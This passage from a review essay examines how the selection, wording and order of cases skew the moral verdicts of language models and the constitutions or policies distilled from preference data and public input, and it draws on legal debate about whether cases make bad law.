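| Push, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Push, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

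GPT-4o's low figure on Switch came mostly from refusals and unclear answers under the original prompt, not from a moral objection. It approved almost every time once the prompt described the situation or asked about permissibility. The two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, approved of Switch under every wording, but so did GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning made verdicts on Switch more robust but not more utilitarian. On Push, the reasoning models tended to approve more often, though their answers depended heavily on the wording.

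Under the original prompt, GPT-4o-mini approved of Switch but almost never of Push, a pattern that suggests the doctrine of double effect. When the question was about permissibility, it approved of both, which removed the reason to propose the doctrine. A team deriving principles from this model's verdicts could therefore add or drop double effect by changing a few words in the question.

The change in verdicts could reflect a real difference between the questions rather than a framing effect. "Should I push him?" asks for advice, and a person could consistently call an act permissible and still advise against it. That cannot explain everything, because GPT-4o-mini said yes to Switch even when the prompt reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". Either way, a team has to decide whether it wants principles about what is permissible or about what a system should recommend, and ask for verdicts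 accordingly.

Verdicts also changed when the prompt stayed the same. Himmelreich gave GPT-4o the original Switch prompt on two occasions nine days apart. The share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%, although OpenAI's service reported the same version of the model. Himmelreich suspects the cause was a change in the software around the model, such as its safety filters.

### Are models more sensitive than people?

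People's verdicts also depend on wording, as the "die" and "saved" versions of the disease problem show. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people directly in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (also listed as *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*). They first gave 22 realistic dilemmas to the models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The technology news site 404 Media lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5.

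The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would be no worse. A second study with 490 participants found the same. Cheung and colleagues also report that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not share, so the phrasing of a question could change the decision while the physical action stayed the same.

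In an example from 404 Media, someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. Do they leave the call to help? Do they stay on the call rather than help? Answering "no" to both is contradictory, because the first "no" means staying and the second means leaving. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the models also showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas, but the human participants did not.

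Omission bias is easy to confuse with a tendency to answer "no". *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents each of 218 dilemmas in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend is waiting for your instruction to kill an injured deer to end its suffering, and the question is whether you will give it. In the other version, the friend is about to kill the deer anyway, and the question is whether you will stop them. Answering "no" to both lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so Lee and colleagues count it as omission bias. But a model that tends to say "no" would give the same answers, so the two biases can't be distinguished with this design.

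Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than allowing one could also reasonably answer "no" to both, because they see the two versions as different cases.

The same study also shows a clear selection effect. To choose the 218 dilemmas, the researchers had a model answer a pool of 657 from five philosophical viewpoints, and kept those on which the viewpoints favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models they tested showed omission bias in about 30% of the chosen dilemmas, compared with 17% in a random sample of the whole pool and 12% in a sample of the rejected ones. A team that studied only hard cases would therefore overestimate how often models show a bias towards inaction, though such cases may well be the most useful for testing a principle.

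It is less clear how models respond to a series of decisions. *TPvG* (Zhang, Yu and Liu, 2026) tested 11 models on a text version of an experiment with people, in which the participant can give up money to spare someone painful electric shocks. The models kept £0.36 on average when they made a single choice and £7.28 when they chose trial by trial. People also keep more in the sequential version. But the question changed too, from "What would you choose to do?" to "How much do you choose to spend this trial?", so the difference may have little to do with the sequence. When the text described the other person's hand reacting to each shock, the models' average fell to £4.86, whereas people had kept more as the original experiment became more realistic.

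### From choices to a ranking of principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring an effect on principles. The researchers worked with seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. They described a violation of each in one sentence and asked models which of two violations was worse. They tried to infer how each model ranked the principles from its answers on all 21 possible pairs. They did this with six sets of violations, from the most to the least severe, and repeated every question with the two options swapped.

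The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4. In 26 of the 30 comparisons (five models on six sets each), swapping the options changed the ranking, or changed whether or how the choices failed to form one. Choices fail to form a ranking if, for example, a model treats disloyalty as worse than unfairness, unfairness as worse than disrespect for authority, and disrespect as worse than disloyalty. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in three of its six sets. In one of Grok's sets, swapping the options moved physical care from first place to sixth.

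This test is demanding because seven principles can form 5,040 different rankings, and two rankings count as different even if only two neighbouring principles have swapped places. Many of the choices were also far from decisive. Only 8 of the 60 sets of answers fitted a single ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair. A small bias towards the first option could easily change some of the closer choices.

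When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. They call this an artefact because several models' average rankings matched none of their individual ones. Averaging over the two orders is still a sensible way to cancel a bias towards one position, but averaging over different violations is harder to justify, because a minor injury might matter less than a serious betrayal. A published ranking could hide how much a model's answers depend on the order or on the violations chosen.

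The researchers inferred these rankings from the models' choices rather than asking the models to write a principle. They also put each pair in a separate prompt, so the experiment concerns the order of options within a question, not the order of cases in a series. The violations of physical care were more severe than those of loyalty in every set, which may partly explain why care ranked first.

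*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to name the moral theory behind their verdicts. In Switch, all five judged it permissible to divert the trolley and labelled that verdict utilitarian. The verdict fits double effect equally well, so a team should not count the label as extra evidence for a fewest-deaths rule.

No published experiment appears to have varied the order in which a model is given a series of dilemmas and then asked it to state a principle, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman's question about double effect has no known counterpart for models. The results on long lists make an order effect plausible, especially if the cases are in blocks, but a model that miscounts labels could still detect the contrast between Switch and Push.

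### Larger and newer models

Many of these experiments used models that were old by the end of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. Even GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are older than the strongest public models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. None of the studies with named models tested any of those three.

Larger models did better on some measures. In Lee and colleagues' study, omission bias fell from 55% to 30% between the smaller and larger versions of Gemma 3, and from 49% to 11% between those of Llama 3.1. Li and colleagues found that larger open models were generally somewhat less sensitive to both the order and the choice of examples, though GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order than to choice.

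Having models reason before they answer has given mixed results. Lee and colleagues reduced omission bias by prompting models to consider moral principles first, although some models then became more likely to favour action under both wordings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and these still changed 19% of their verdicts when the form of the question changed. The models more often checked and reconsidered their reasoning on the dilemmas where their verdicts were least stable, probably because those dilemmas were harder.

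Newer models may well be more consistent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's 40-point gap on a task that only required counting easy labels is a reason to test them rather than assume it. A team that sorts thousands of cases with a small, cheap model could also run into problems that the best models no longer have.

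## Principles extracted from labelled data

The experiments described so far mostly recorded models' verdicts on cases. Several research groups have gone further and had language models write the principles from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one people preferred. None of their studies isolates the effect of changing the cases, but their methods and published constitutions show several places where the choice of cases can influence the resulting principles.

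### The five steps of Inverse Constitutional AI

Findeis and colleagues look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original labels as possible. Their method, Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), has five steps:

1. A model looks at one pair at a time and proposes short rules that could explain the label, such as "select the more polite output". A concern can enter the constitution only if some pair brings it up.
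2. A second model turns each proposal into a list of numbers, so that proposals with similar meanings lie close together, and an algorithm sorts them into a fixed number of clusters. If most pairs differ in style, a few proposals about safety may end up in a cluster with unrelated ones.
3. The procedure keeps one proposal from each cluster at random. A common theme and a rare one then count equally, but luck decides which wording represents each cluster.
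4. A model applies every remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant". Common kinds of case supply most of these votes.
5. The procedure drops principles that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs, ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top few, usually five.

The ranking in the last step favours broad principles. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs, "prefer the longer answer" is relevant to 900 and right in 55% of them. It scores 495 − 405 = 90. "Prefer the answer that warns of a danger" is relevant to 100 and right in 90% of them, so it scores 90 − 10 = 80. If the sample had contained 120 pairs about dangers, the second principle would have scored 96 and probably ranked higher. Changing the mix of cases by two percentage points could therefore change which principle gets the last place in the constitution.

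The order of the pairs should matter very little, because each one is in a separate prompt. The order of the principles might matter in the fourth step, where the model applies several at once from the same prompt.

Testing and filtering still help. When Findeis and colleagues replaced both steps with a random choice of principles, accuracy fell on all four datasets they tried. On one it fell from 66% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

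### Different cases, different constitutions

Findeis and colleagues also tested a set of possibly biased principles on several large datasets. One came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write their own prompts and pick the better of two answers. Another was PRISM, a collection of conversations between people from many backgrounds and 21 models, often about values and controversial topics. In the table, accuracy is how often a principle favours the answer people preferred, among the pairs it applies to.

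| "Select the response that…" | Chatbot Arena: coverage | Chatbot Arena: accuracy | PRISM: coverage | PRISM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 10% | 41% | 46% | 58% |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 11% | 57% | 31% | 49% |
| promotes divisive political statements | 2% | 52% | 7% | 39% |
| provides a numbered list format | 46% | 62% | 18% | 72% |

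When two answers differed in neutrality, people in PRISM tended to prefer the more neutral one, while visitors to Chatbot Arena tended to reject it. ICAI could therefore extract opposite principles from the two datasets. Neutrality also came up more than four times as often in PRISM, probably because of the topics people discussed there. But both the people and the prompts differed, so it is unclear from the table how much of the contrast comes from the choice of cases.

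In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues (2025) look for patterns in which answers people prefer. They use sparse autoencoders, neural networks that break a text's numerical representation into separate features, instead of asking a language model to guess why someone preferred an answer.

The same difficulty affects a comparison of two groups of PRISM participants. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which people born in one region had preferred Mistral-7b, a small open model, to another model, and 80 pairs in which people born in another region had rejected Llama-2-7b. The first group's constitutions consistently favoured concise answers, while the second group's were more varied and often favoured detail. A model given the first group's constitutions matched 77% of that group's labels but only 38% of the other group's.

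Mistral-7b won every pair in the first set and Llama-2-7b lost every pair in the second, so the constitutions may describe the two models' styles as much as the groups' tastes. This makes it unsafe to conclude from them that people in one region like brevity. Pairs selected in the same way from everyone else in PRISM might have produced much the same principles, but the researchers did not make that comparison. They do warn that several explanations may fit a group's labels and that someone could pick the one that suits a prejudice.

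Repeated runs on one dataset also gave different principles. Findeis and colleagues ran ICAI six times on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 labelled pairs, drawing 65 new pairs for each run and testing the resulting constitution on 65 others. The constitution with median accuracy favoured answers that were redundant, "overly verbose and repetitive", and full of vivid imagery. The least accurate one favoured a neutral tone and correct spelling, and shared no principles with the median one. Three of the six constitutions included principles favouring redundant or verbose answers.

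Accuracy would not have helped the team choose between the runs. It ranged from 63% to 72%, a spread that chance could easily produce with only 65 test pairs.

Some of this variation comes from the procedure itself. Every run for one Chatbot Arena user used the same 12 labelled pairs, yet one constitution mentioned the word "plagiarism" and another the historical timeline of The Beatles. By contrast, all three published constitutions for the PRISM group that had preferred Mistral-7b included being "concise and to the point" and avoiding repetition. A strong common pattern in the cases can apparently outweigh randomness in the procedure. The AlpacaEval runs changed both the cases and the random choices, so they do not show how much each contributed.

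### Different constitutions for the same labels

Different models can also produce different constitutions from the same cases. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran ICAI on PRISM with two models, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek's principles were largely about relationships and storytelling, such as understanding the user's concern or fully embodying a character. GPT-4o-mini's were more practical, such as giving advice on managing cash flow or not mentioning previous recipe failures. Using their own constitutions, DeepSeek matched 65.7% of the held-out labels and GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0%.

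The same problem arose with Switch and Push, where several rules fitted the same verdicts. But the equal scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the judging model's own preferences also affect its choices. In Findeis and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o matched 73% of the AlpacaEval labels without a constitution and 68% with one. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) gave a model an irrelevant constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, and tested it on Anthropic's data about which of two answers is less harmful. The model matched 57% of the labels, compared with 61% when it used a constitution that ICAI had extracted from the same kind of data.

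Clifford and colleagues therefore separate three roles. One model proposes the principles, an annotator decides how each principle votes on each pair, and an executor combines the votes into a decision. The executor can be a language model that reads the whole constitution, or a simple rule such as majority vote. A list of principles doesn't settle conflicts between them, so if one favours brevity and another detailed steps, the executor has to decide which matters more.

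The researchers tested both kinds of executor with six models on three datasets. With ICAI's principles, a language model and a majority vote chose the same answer in 73% of held-out pairs. On average, the language model matched 64.5% of people's labels and the majority vote matched 60.7%, which suggests that the model added something the principles did not contain.

Models also disagreed when applying the principles. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six models and had all six apply them. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they voted for the same answer 72% of the time with ICAI's principles and 73% with an improved set. One model applying the same principles twice voted the same way about 81% of the time. Random votes would agree half the time, so these rates suggest that the principles leave a lot of room for interpretation.

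Agreement varied widely between models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek agreed on 80% of votes, about as often as one model agreed with itself, while GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with each of the others only 65% to 67% of the time. Two teams with the same cases and candidate principles could therefore keep different sets of principles if one tested them with a small model and the other with a stronger one.

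### Generalising from more than one pair

ICAI's first step tries to draw general principles from a single pair of responses, and Henneking and Beger found that the proposed principles were often too specific. One proposal was to select the response that "engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. Later steps can discard such a principle but cannot rewrite it, and the random choice in the third step may keep it in place of a better one.

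Clifford and colleagues' constitutions partly reflected accidents of the training sample. For each constitution, they repeatedly added whichever principle most improved a majority vote on the training pairs, until they had 30. In DeepSeek's constitution for AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs and to none of the 128 held-out ones. Across all models and datasets, the majority vote matched 69.5% of the training labels but only 60.7% of the held-out labels, losing nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

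Henneking and Beger tried two ways to improve ICAI. First, they asked for more general principles and kept the one closest to the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. They then also looked for pairs whose two answers differed similarly in content, style or sentiment, and gave the model three such pairs in one prompt. On a dataset with clear differences between the answers, accuracy rose from 71% with ICAI to 74% with the first change and 76% with both. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, where the differences are often subtle, all three versions scored about 61%.

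Henneking and Beger kept only pairs whose ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, differed by at least two points, since slight differences might lead to unwanted rules. This probably makes principles easier to extract, but it removes the close calls that show where one principle overrides another. OpenAI does the reverse in its Model Spec, using worked examples near a decision boundary. Putting three pairs in one prompt also means their order could influence the proposed principles. ICAI avoids this by showing pairs one at a time.

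Clifford and colleagues' remedy, ICAI+, rewrites weak principles. A model applies each candidate to as many as 100 labelled pairs. Under most of their settings, the procedure discards candidates with an accuracy below 55%. If accuracy is between 55% and 65%, a model sees some pairs where the principle matched the label and some where it didn't, and writes a more precise version. The new version joins the other candidates, and the process continues until there are 50 principles. Many of the resulting principles contain exceptions, such as one that favours concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

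The exceptions depend on which failures the model happened to be shown, but the principles worked better on new cases. The majority vote's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 60.7% to 64.6%, and its agreement with the language model rose from 73% to 78%. The language model's accuracy rose by only one point, to 65.5%. Two models applying the same principle were hardly more likely to agree than before.

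ICAI+ also produced constitutions with broader principles. When GPT-4o extracted principles from the Chatbot Arena data, their average coverage of the training pairs rose from 13% to 76%. Broader principles are better for reproducing everyday preferences, but they leave less room for principles about unusual situations.

### Rare but serious cases

ICAI+ discards any principle whose coverage falls below a cut-off. For some models the cut-off is 2%, applied once the principle has been tested on more than 50 pairs. For others it is 4%, applied after 20 pairs.

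Suppose a principle about warning people of danger is relevant to 1% of cases. According to the published description, the procedure checks coverage after every pair once it has passed the minimum number of pairs. At the 51st pair, one relevant pair would give a coverage of 1.96%, just below the 2% cut-off, so the principle needs at least two relevant pairs to be kept. The procedure would therefore drop it about 91% of the time. With the 4% cut-off, it would drop it more than 99% of the time.

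The order of the pairs can matter here too. If exactly two of the 100 pairs are relevant to the principle, its coverage is 2%, which meets the cut-off. But the procedure keeps it only if both relevant pairs are among the first 51, which happens in about 26% of random orders. In the other 74%, the procedure discards it before checking all 100 pairs.

Every label counts equally, however serious the case. If a topic makes up 1% of a training set of 800 pairs, a constitution that got all eight of its pairs wrong would be one percentage point less accurate than one that got them all right. Clifford and colleagues report their average accuracy with a margin of about two points, so a team that looked only at accuracy would probably not notice the difference.

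The 10% cut-off in the original ICAI is stricter still. When two answers in PRISM differed in how much they promoted divisive political statements, people preferred the one that did so less 61% of the time. But only 7% of pairs differed in this way, so the default filter would drop a principle against such statements even in a dataset built around controversial topics. Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of social or cultural biases, such as those about gender, in their constitutions, but they warn against concluding that the data contained none, because such biases often affect only small parts of a dataset.

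A lower cut-off would keep some important principles, but it would also let in more accidents like the hot sauce. A team could instead collect more cases on the rare topic, perhaps including imagined scenarios, or decide in advance to keep certain principles whatever their coverage.

### Adding people's reasons and values

Bell and colleagues used Grounded Constitutional AI to produce the constitution that their survey participants preferred. The method partly takes the second approach, drawing half of its principles from preference pairs and half from general statements about how AI should behave.

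For the first half, a model turns annotators' written reasons into principles. Knowing the reason can change the principle drawn from the same case and label. In one example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. A model that saw only the label might infer a preference for detail. But the annotator's reasons were about tone, because the shorter answer asked the user to rephrase "in English", which seemed dismissive.

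However, reasons cannot make up for missing cases, and the scoring still puts principles that cover rare cases at a disadvantage. Bell and colleagues divide a principle's correct votes by the number of relevant pairs plus nine. A principle that is right in all three of its relevant pairs therefore scores 3/12, or 25%, while one that is right in 600 of 1,000 scores 59%. A principle that is never wrong would need 14 relevant pairs to beat the second score.

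The second half comes from PRISM participants' general statements about AI. Bell and colleagues group these statements into clusters of at least three, favouring clusters whose statements are close in meaning. There are no preference pairs to test these principles against, so a concern can survive even if it rarely comes up in conversation, as long as several people mention it in their statements.

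All ten principles in the ICAI constitution are about giving clear, detailed and helpful answers, while the grounded constitution also includes avoiding "false or harmful information" and acting impartially. Of 51 participants who compared the two, 41 preferred the grounded one for their own use. When participants explained their choices, all 70 explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured it.

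This is good evidence that people noticed what the preference pairs had left out. But it does not show that written reasons improve a constitution, because Bell and colleagues added the reasons and the general statements together. Testing a version with reasons but no general statements would have separated their effects.

Another 50 participants rated principles from both constitutions one at a time. They rated the ICAI principles about as highly as the others, and slightly higher for fairness. A reviewer who checks principles individually may therefore approve every one without noticing that the list contains nothing about harm.

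### Editing a constitution batch by batch

ICAI collects all its candidate principles before choosing any. Multi-Agent Constitution Learning, which Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) present in *MAC*, instead revises one constitution step by step. Its main task is to mark private information in legal, medical and financial documents, so its rules are much narrower than most principles for AI behaviour.

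The constitution starts empty. One model applies it to a batch of eight documents, and software compares the results with the correct labels. A second model looks at a sample of the errors and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and another writes any new wording. The change is kept only if it improves the score on that batch. Otherwise the system tries a few more times, and if no change improves the score, it keeps the old constitution. The system goes through 160 training documents three times, periodically tests the current constitution on 16 others, and returns the version that did best on those 16.

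The learned rules follow the labels closely. In European court judgments, the system learned to mark dates of personal events such as births and deaths. In clinical documents, where more than half of the text was labelled private, it learned to mark subtypes of heart failure. Most teams would accept this selection effect, because what counts as private differs between the two fields.

Less acceptably, the order of the batches could also determine whether a faulty rule survives. Suppose the system missed several birth dates in the first batch, so it adds the rule "mark every date". The second batch contains only public dates, so the rule causes errors and the system removes it. If the public dates come first, they produce no errors and no rule. The system then adds "mark every date" after the birth dates and may keep it. Going through the documents three times gives it a chance to correct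 this, as does choosing the version that scores best on the 16 validation documents. But if a topic appears in 1% of documents, there is an 85% chance that none of those 16 contains it.

Thareja and colleagues compare their method with several others but report no test of different batch orders or different samples of documents. With the smallest model on financial documents, their method scored 30 out of 100 in one comparison, but 17 and 14 in two others that should have used the same set-up. The models' answers were partly random, and the constitution may have come from a separate run, so these differences don't show whether order matters.

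Unlike ICAI, the method lets developers set the relative importance of two kinds of error. They tell the models in the prompts that missing private information is worse than marking too much. However, the rule for accepting a change uses a standard score that weighs both errors equally. A team worried about rare but serious errors could give them more weight in that score as well.

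## People who write AI policy from cases

People who write AI policy from cases often choose the cases too. Several teams have described how they did this, but none gave similar groups different sets of cases to see whether they would write different rules. Their accounts can therefore show where the cases could skew the rules, but not by how much.

### From online questions to a collection of cases

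*Case Repositories* describes a four-step process for building a collection of cases with verdicts, using requests for legal advice as its example. The researchers first gathered 33 questions that someone might ask a chatbot. Many came from a Reddit forum about legal problems, and the researchers lightly edited some of them. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users says the company shows ads and sells user data, and asks what its legal strategy should be.

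Forum posts include situations that a drafting team might never think of, but they leave out questions people would ask only in private. The researchers also looked for cases where values might conflict, so the collection probably contains fewer routine requests than a real chatbot would receive.

In the second step, 20 legal experts met online in groups of three or four. They saw the questions and five types of answer: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, specific advice that cites relevant facts, and a follow-up question. They discussed which types were appropriate and what this depended on. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated, whether its ad providers also collected data, whether children played, what data it gathered and what its terms of service said.

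This step adds knowledge that the person asking may lack. The experts' answers are also close to being principles, because each names a feature that should affect the verdict. But the features they name depend on the case. Most of the features for the game company concern data privacy, whereas a case about a tenant facing eviction would have made the experts think of court deadlines and local housing law. The researchers based the five types of answer on how OpenAI's models responded at the time, which may have kept the experts from considering other approaches.

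Third, GPT-4 wrote new versions of each question by varying one of these features. This fills gaps with little effort. If the researchers wrote three versions for each of five features, the 33 questions would become 495 new cases. These should not count as 495 independent cases, because they would all come from the same 33 questions.

In the published examples, GPT-4 was supposed to vary only whether the ad providers collected data, but it also rewrote the owner's question. In the original, the owner asked an open question about what the legal strategy should include. In all three new versions, the owner asked specifically about privacy, advertising rules and user consent. Experts who thought the owner's most urgent problem was something else, such as the in-game purchases, would have less reason to mention it. A person can catch such changes by comparing each new version with the original.

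In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each answer is, and edit cases that make no sense. The researchers planned to assign cases at random to help keep one group's tastes from deciding the verdicts on one kind of case, but everyone would still draw from the same collection. The researchers also suggest that cases on which people have no firm view may make poor precedents. Dropping these cases would leave a collection with firmer verdicts, but it would hide where a principle should leave room for judgment.

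The process ends with cases and verdicts, so distilling a written policy from them would be a separate step.

### Starting from general statements

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a different approach called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform, to vote on general statements about how an AI system should behave, and they could add their own for others to vote on. Anthropic then turned widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it.

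Nobody had to judge a case, so no unusual case could distort the result directly. But the organisers supplied the first statements, which could influence participants in much the same way as a first set of cases. These statements suggest which topics belong in a constitution and show newcomers what a contribution should look like. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting a policy exercise with a few examples, partly because they establish how long and how abstract the contributions should be. Participants who read "the AI should be honest" first will probably write more statements of that kind, and fewer about what a chatbot should tell a frightened patient.

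Timing also matters, because everyone can vote on a statement that is there from the start, but only a few people can vote on one that a participant adds near the end. Agreement on a general statement may also hide disagreement about cases. Two people can both vote for protecting privacy when one is thinking of medical records and the other of a politician's emails.

### Ranking answers to selected prompts

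For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to help review its Model Spec. They worked from cases without reading the document. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices.

OpenAI chose the prompts in advance. They were synthetic, related to the Model Spec, and focused on situations where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, OpenAI generated three answers meant to cover a range of realistic opinions and added a fourth from GPT-4o. Participants could also write their own criteria for a good answer, which gave them some way to express a view missing from the four answers.

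OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to it. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure depends on the mix of prompts. If agreement were 90% on prompts about honesty and 60% on prompts about the limits of speech, two honesty prompts for every speech prompt would give 80% overall. Reversing the proportions would give 70%, with no change in anyone's views. OpenAI acknowledges that its selection of prompts shaped the feedback. It also points out that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read the document, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the text.

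OpenAI then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce the largest disagreements. In one approach, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes. In the other, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. The researcher sometimes noticed things the model missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

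OpenAI also tried showing the model conversations in large batches and one at a time, and the resulting proposals overlapped substantially. This is mildly reassuring for teams that worry about how many cases to put in a prompt. But both versions used the same collection of conversations, so neither set of proposals could include a topic that OpenAI had left out.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the update included guidance on political content. During the internal review, staff considered risks that don't show up in a single conversation, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. Participants had judged each situation in isolation. Someone ranking answers to a request for erotica, for example, did not have to consider what a permissive rule would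 mean for children's safety.

The review could therefore correct some of the skew from the choice of prompts, though it also left the final decisions to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### Students who write rules with and without shared cases

Kuo and colleagues ran the closest thing to an experiment on writing policy from cases. In two university classes, students spent three days writing rules for using generative AI in their coursework. The researchers randomly assigned half of each class to the full version of PolicyCraft, a website for drafting rules together. These students could add cases, vote on whether to allow each one, and attach them to rules. The other half used a version without these features, though they could still mention cases in discussion. Both versions began with the same three rules from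 the instructors, and the full version also included two cases illustrating each rule.

At the end, students voted on the rules their own group had written. A rule had majority support if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of students in the group. The last row of the table shows how evenly the votes were split, from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (an even split).

| | Class 1, no case features | Class 1, case features | Class 2, no case features | Class 2, case features |
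|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Average split of votes | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

In both classes, almost three quarters of the rules written with the case features won majority support, compared with 23% and 37% of those written without them. In the second class, the two groups wrote nearly the same number of popular rules, and the difference was mainly that the group without the case features wrote more unpopular ones. The full version required every rule to have at least one case before the final vote, which may have discouraged half-formed proposals.

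Only two groups used each version, and students in the same group influenced each other, so one persuasive student could have affected a whole group's result. The researchers also varied several features at once. Shared cases plausibly help people agree, but these limitations make the evidence thin. The study also doesn't show how different cases would have changed the rules, because the researchers randomised which tool the students used and let them come up with most of the cases themselves.

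Groups with and without the case features wrote different kinds of rules. One group without them wrote that students should be allowed to use certain AI tools to fix coding errors. The corresponding group with the case features let students generate a broad outline of a program with AI, but not a step-by-step one. Students from outside the classes did not rate either set of rules reliably higher. Some found the rules written from cases clearer about what was allowed, and others found them too long to keep track of. One instructor noticed that several of these rules were near duplicates.

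Students relied on cases even when the website had no features for them. They reported that specific cases prompted 53% of their changes without the case features and 58% with them. The difference was larger for other students' cases, which prompted 19% of changes without the features and 32% with them. A group that drafts in general terms may therefore still be working from private cases that nobody else can question.

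### The case against cases

Lawyers were arguing about how cases shape principles long before anyone wrote AI policy. In common law countries such as England and the United States, judges make rules as they settle disputes, and later courts treat those decisions as precedents. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes considered it a merit that the common law "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards".

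In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that having a real dispute in view is an advantage when writing a rule. A rule will apply to many future cases, so whoever writes it has to estimate what those cases will be like. Schauer draws on psychological research to argue that the dispute before the court distorts this estimate. The dispute is the easiest example to picture, so it seems more common than it is, just as someone who buys insurance a week after a hurricane is likely to overestimate the chance of another. People also start from that dispute and adjust too little for other cases, and its most striking features draw their attention away from others.

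A judge must also decide the dispute and will want to be fair to the people in it. The easiest rule to announce is then the one that gives them the right result, even if it gives others the wrong result later.

Schauer's best-known example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 case in which an Alabama official had sued the newspaper for libel. Large damages threatened to cripple the civil rights movement. The US Supreme Court responded with a rule that made it very hard for public officials to win libel cases, and Schauer notes that no other country endorsed it in the next forty years. Schauer argues that the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule if they had simply been asked for one about libel and public figures, but does not say that the rule they wrote is wrong.

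Nobody can rerun history to check this, and Schauer concedes that the examples may be unrepresentative. An experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon, described in Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006), gives more direct support. Participants decided whether someone was liable for a defamatory message on an internet bulletin board. The answer depended partly on whether such boards are like newspapers, which have more protection. The researchers varied what participants read about the defendant's character. Those who read good things were more inclined to find for the defendant, and they also changed their view of whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper to fit their verdict.

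The defendant's character has no bearing on what a bulletin board is like, so this is a clear case of skew. It affected a general judgment, not just a verdict. It also suggests that drafting teams could counter skew by removing details that make the people in a case likeable or unpleasant, unless those details matter to the rule.

### Does drafting without cases do better?

Schauer grants that legislators have the same weakness. They often act after a single shocking event, and some laws carry a victim's name. People who draft in the abstract may also fixate on an example they remember. Schauer suspects that an imagined case distorts a rule less than a real one, partly because nobody has to decide it, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. PolicyCraft's students used cases about equally often with either version, which makes the comparison harder still.

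Drafting without cases can also miss consequences. Rachlinski's examples include RICO, a law the US Congress designed to fight the mafia. Prosecutors and private parties later used it in many ways its drafters had not foreseen, including against tobacco companies and anti-abortion protesters. A few well-chosen cases might have shown the drafters how broadly their wording applied. Rachlinski concludes that neither method is better in general.

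Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), accepts most of Schauer's criticism but thinks ordinary legal habits partly correct the problem. Before announcing a rule, judges search earlier decisions for precedents and analogies. A judge who is tempted to abandon a rule because it gives a bad result in the current case will usually find at least one earlier case in which it worked well. Sherwin thinks the search itself is useful, because comparing the facts of several cases broadens the judge's view even if none of the analogies is convincing.

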